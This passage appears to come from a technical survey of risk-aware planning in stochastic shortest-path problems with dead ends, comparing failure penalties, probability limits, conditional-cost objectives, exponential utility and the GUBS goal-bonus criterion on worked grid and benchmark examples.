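They write that raising $D$ alone can't ensure this. That is true in their example, where the state's only action costs $\epsilon(D+1)$ and reaches the goal with probability $\epsilon$, because the cost rises with $D$. If the action has a fixed cost $k$ instead, a penalty $D$ above $k/\epsilon$ is enough. But for any penalty, the paradox arises in some other problem with a larger action cost.

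Suppose the agent in the fire-pit grid can stop in any square and lose 1 point, the same penalty as for falling into the pit. In cost form, both outcomes cost $D = G+H = 2$. The agent gives up at the start when the step cost exceeds about 0.306. Below that value, its hazard probability is at most 2.7%. The policies with hazard probabilities of 3.6%, 18.9%, 79.4% and 89.0% are never optimal, because giving up is better at the step costs that previously made them optimal. This protection requires a harmless way to stop, which a drone in mid-flight may not have.

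At a step cost of 0.04, the agent follows the lexicographic policy from the start of the grid if the penalty $D$ is above about 2.9, and from every square if it is above about 3.6. Freire and Delgado's proof gives a simpler sufficient value for comparing two policies: the safer policy's expected cost divided by its advantage in success probability. For the two safest policies from the start, this is $0.307/0.0137 \approx 22$, which is much larger than necessary because it ignores the riskier policy's cost. Freire and Delgado also prove that no single penalty gives the safest policy in every problem.

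The designer still has to choose $D$ without knowing what failure probability it will produce, and a low penalty can make the agent prefer a route that is both riskier and more expensive when it succeeds. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (2026), compare a safe route that always costs 20 with a risky route that succeeds 40% of the time. The risky route costs 25 when it succeeds, but failures happen after a cost of only 5. With a failure penalty of 10, its expected cost is

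$$0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times (5+10) = 19,$$

so the agent chooses it. The penalty has to exceed about 11.7 before the agent prefers the safe route.

### A limit on the probability of failure

A designer can set the acceptable risk directly by limiting the failure probability. The best plan may then be a mixture of policies. In the earlier fire-pit grid example with a 10% limit, the best plan puts about 42% of the weight on the policy with an 18.9% failure probability and the rest on the one with a 3.6% probability.

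Otsubo finds such mixtures by treating the problem as a game. An opponent divides its weight between the cost of the trip and the failure probability to maximise the agent's weighted total, and the agent chooses a policy to minimise that total. The solution is a probability distribution over deterministic policies, and the agent draws one policy from it before setting off.

To make the calculation manageable, Otsubo adds a small imaginary chance of failure, $1-\gamma$, to every step. This never underestimates the failure probability, so any policy that meets the limit with the added failures also meets it without them. But it overestimates the risk of long trips. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the grid's risk-free policy appears to fail 0.8% of the time, so it would not meet a 0.5% limit.

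Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that had to steer around two obstacles and a wall, with a 5% limit on collisions. Compared with a policy that minimised collisions, the new policy reduced the average cost of a successful trip from 19.3 to 16.1, but collisions rose from 9 to 3,014 in 100,000 episodes, or about 3%. The added chance of failure is roughly 1.6 percentage points over a 16-step trip, which may explain most of the gap between the 3% collision rate and the 5% limit.

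A risk limit doesn't settle whether the cost of failed trips should count. A delivery company pays for the fuel on a failed flight, but Roche and colleagues give the example of firefighting drones, where the time a drone flies before crashing contributes nothing to putting out the fire. The choice makes a large difference in the fire-pit grid:

| Hazard probability from the start | Average steps, all trips | Average steps, successful trips |
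|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| 1.4% | 6.68 | 6.67 |
| 2.7% | 6.36 | 6.37 |
| 3.6% | 6.33 | 6.35 |
| 18.9% | 5.91 | 6.14 |
| 79.4% | 5.13 | 6.28 |
| 89.0% | 5.02 | 6.13 |

From the 18.9% policy to the 89.0% policy, the average trip gets 0.89 steps shorter, but the average successful trip gets only 0.01 steps shorter. Almost all the apparent gain in speed comes from trips that end early in the pit.

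Roche and colleagues therefore minimise the average cost of successful trips and require a minimum probability of success. The best action can then depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated. In a version of their example, a slow action costs 5 and reaches the goal 10% of the time; otherwise the agent stays where it is. A fast action costs 1 and reaches the goal 60% of the time; otherwise the agent ends up in a dead end. If the agent tries the slow action once and then the fast one, it succeeds 64% of the time, and its successful trips cost 5.84 on average. If it instead chooses between the actions at random, with the same probabilities on every attempt, its successful trips cost 6.13 on average when those probabilities are set to give 64% success.

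This objective can create a different incentive to fail. In Roche and colleagues' algorithm, a successful trip scores its total cost minus a threshold, a failed trip scores zero, and the agent minimises the average score. Once a trip has cost more than the threshold, failing scores lower than succeeding. Only the required success probability limits this incentive, because the algorithm raises the threshold until the policy meets the requirement.

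In one of the benchmark problems, a vehicle has to cross a grid where its tyres may go flat. The lexicographic policy always reaches the goal, at a cost of 47.1. With a required success probability of 2%, the new method succeeds on only about 2% of trips, at an average cost of 28.4 per success. A designer should therefore set the requirement to the success rate they want, rather than the lowest they could tolerate, because the agent may fail as often as the requirement allows.

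Across 16 benchmark problems, the method reduced the cost of successful trips by 10% to 50% on average compared with lexicographic planning. These averages cover 20 required success probabilities, including very low ones, so part of the reduction comes from accepting more failures. Roche and colleagues also tested a conventional risk limit combined with a failure penalty. In the tyre problem, a penalty of 100 made the agent reach the goal every time, whatever success probability they required, so the limit had no effect.

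The method needs whole-number costs and a fixed budget, and exceeding it counts as failure. Because the planner tracks the accumulated cost, the tyre problem grows from 1,302 states to about 112,000. The algorithm still solved every benchmark in under five seconds, but the number of states grows in proportion to the budget.

### Changing the agent's attitude to risk

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral. This can change if the agent instead maximises the average of $U(w)$, where $w$ is a trip's total return and $U$ is a *utility function*. The most common nonlinear choice is exponential. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, write it as $-\gamma^w$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse agent, and as $\gamma^w$ with $\gamma$ above 1 for a risk-seeking one.

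With exponential utility, the agent's choice depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their ratios. Suppose a safe route always takes 12 steps, and a short route always takes 4 but ends in the pit 5% of the time. With $U(w) = -(1/2)^w$, $G = H = 1$ and a step cost of 0.04, the safe route has an expected utility of −0.70 and the short route −0.64, so the agent takes the short route. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by 10, the expected utilities become −0.03 and about −155, so the agent takes the safe route. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choice at both scales.

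The average utility can also be infinite when every policy is certain to reach the goal. In Liu and Koenig's example, each step reaches the goal with probability 1/2, and the agent can choose an action that costs 1 per step or one that costs 2. With the same utility function, a trip of $t$ steps at the lower cost has probability $2^{-t}$ and utility $-2^t$. Each length therefore contributes −1 to the average, and the sum is minus infinity. The higher-cost action also has an average utility of minus infinity, so comparing the averages doesn't show that the lower-cost action is better.

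Something similar happens in the fire-pit grid. The safest action in (4,1) is to move down into the wall, which leaves the agent in place 90% of the time. With $U(w) = -(1/2)^w$, if the agent repeats this move until it slips free, its average utility is minus infinity at any step cost above $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.152$. A risk-averse agent would then rather risk the pit, because very long delays dominate its average utility.

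### Utility with a bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado avoid infinite values by using a bounded utility for cost. Their criterion, GUBS, short for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantic", gives a trip with total cost $C$ the utility

$$u(C) + K_g \quad \text{if it reaches the goal, and} \quad u(C) \quad \text{if it does not.}$$

Here $u$ falls as the cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum. If the bonus $K_g$ is larger than the difference between these bounds, any trip that reaches the goal is better than any trip that fails, whatever their costs. Policies can still accept a lower probability of success in exchange for speed.

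The bonus $K_g$ limits how much success probability the agent will give up. If the utility for cost ranges from 0 to 1, the agent can prefer a policy to a safer one only if its success probability is more than $K_g/(1+K_g)$ times the safer policy's. When some policy always succeeds, a bonus of 1 therefore guarantees a success probability of at least 50%, and a bonus of 9 guarantees at least 90%. These guarantees hold in every problem, which is an advantage over a failure penalty.

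The actual risk can be much lower than the guarantee allows. Suppose $u(C) = e^{-0.1C}$ in the fire-pit grid, each step costs 1, and falling into the pit has infinite cost and therefore zero utility. Among the seven policies in the table, the agent prefers the 2.7% policy when $K_g$ is below 0.48, the 1.4% policy when it is between 0.48 and 1.24, and the risk-free policy when it is above 1.24. It never chooses the others, because failing early earns no utility. These thresholds apply only to the policies in the table, and a policy that also considers past costs might do better.

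In the river problem, a bonus of 1 gave a success probability above 96% at all three current strengths that Freire and Delgado tested. But with the strongest current, GUBS had a lower success probability than the penalty method for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to their utility function $e^{-0.1C}$ being risk-averse, but by Liu and Koenig's definition it is risk-seeking. Its average utility is 0.57 for an equal chance of a cost of 0 or 20, and 0.37 for a certain cost of 10. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number brought the results closer to the penalty method's.

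A designer using GUBS has to choose both the bonus and the utility function. Changing the units of cost changes the agent's preferences unless the designer adjusts the utility function to match. Roche and colleagues also point out that the bonus does not directly specify the policy's success probability. GUBS therefore suits a designer who can say how much delay matters compared with reaching the goal, but a designer who has to meet a fixed safety standard is better served by a risk limit.

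Planning is also harder because the best action can depend on the accumulated cost. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (2019) shows how to compute optimal policies exactly, and *GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) develops the approach further. A related thesis, *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* (Crispino, 2023), compares value iteration with a search guided by estimates of the remaining cost and chance of success. The guided search can be faster when the problem is very large or good estimates are available. Otherwise, the simpler value iteration may work better.
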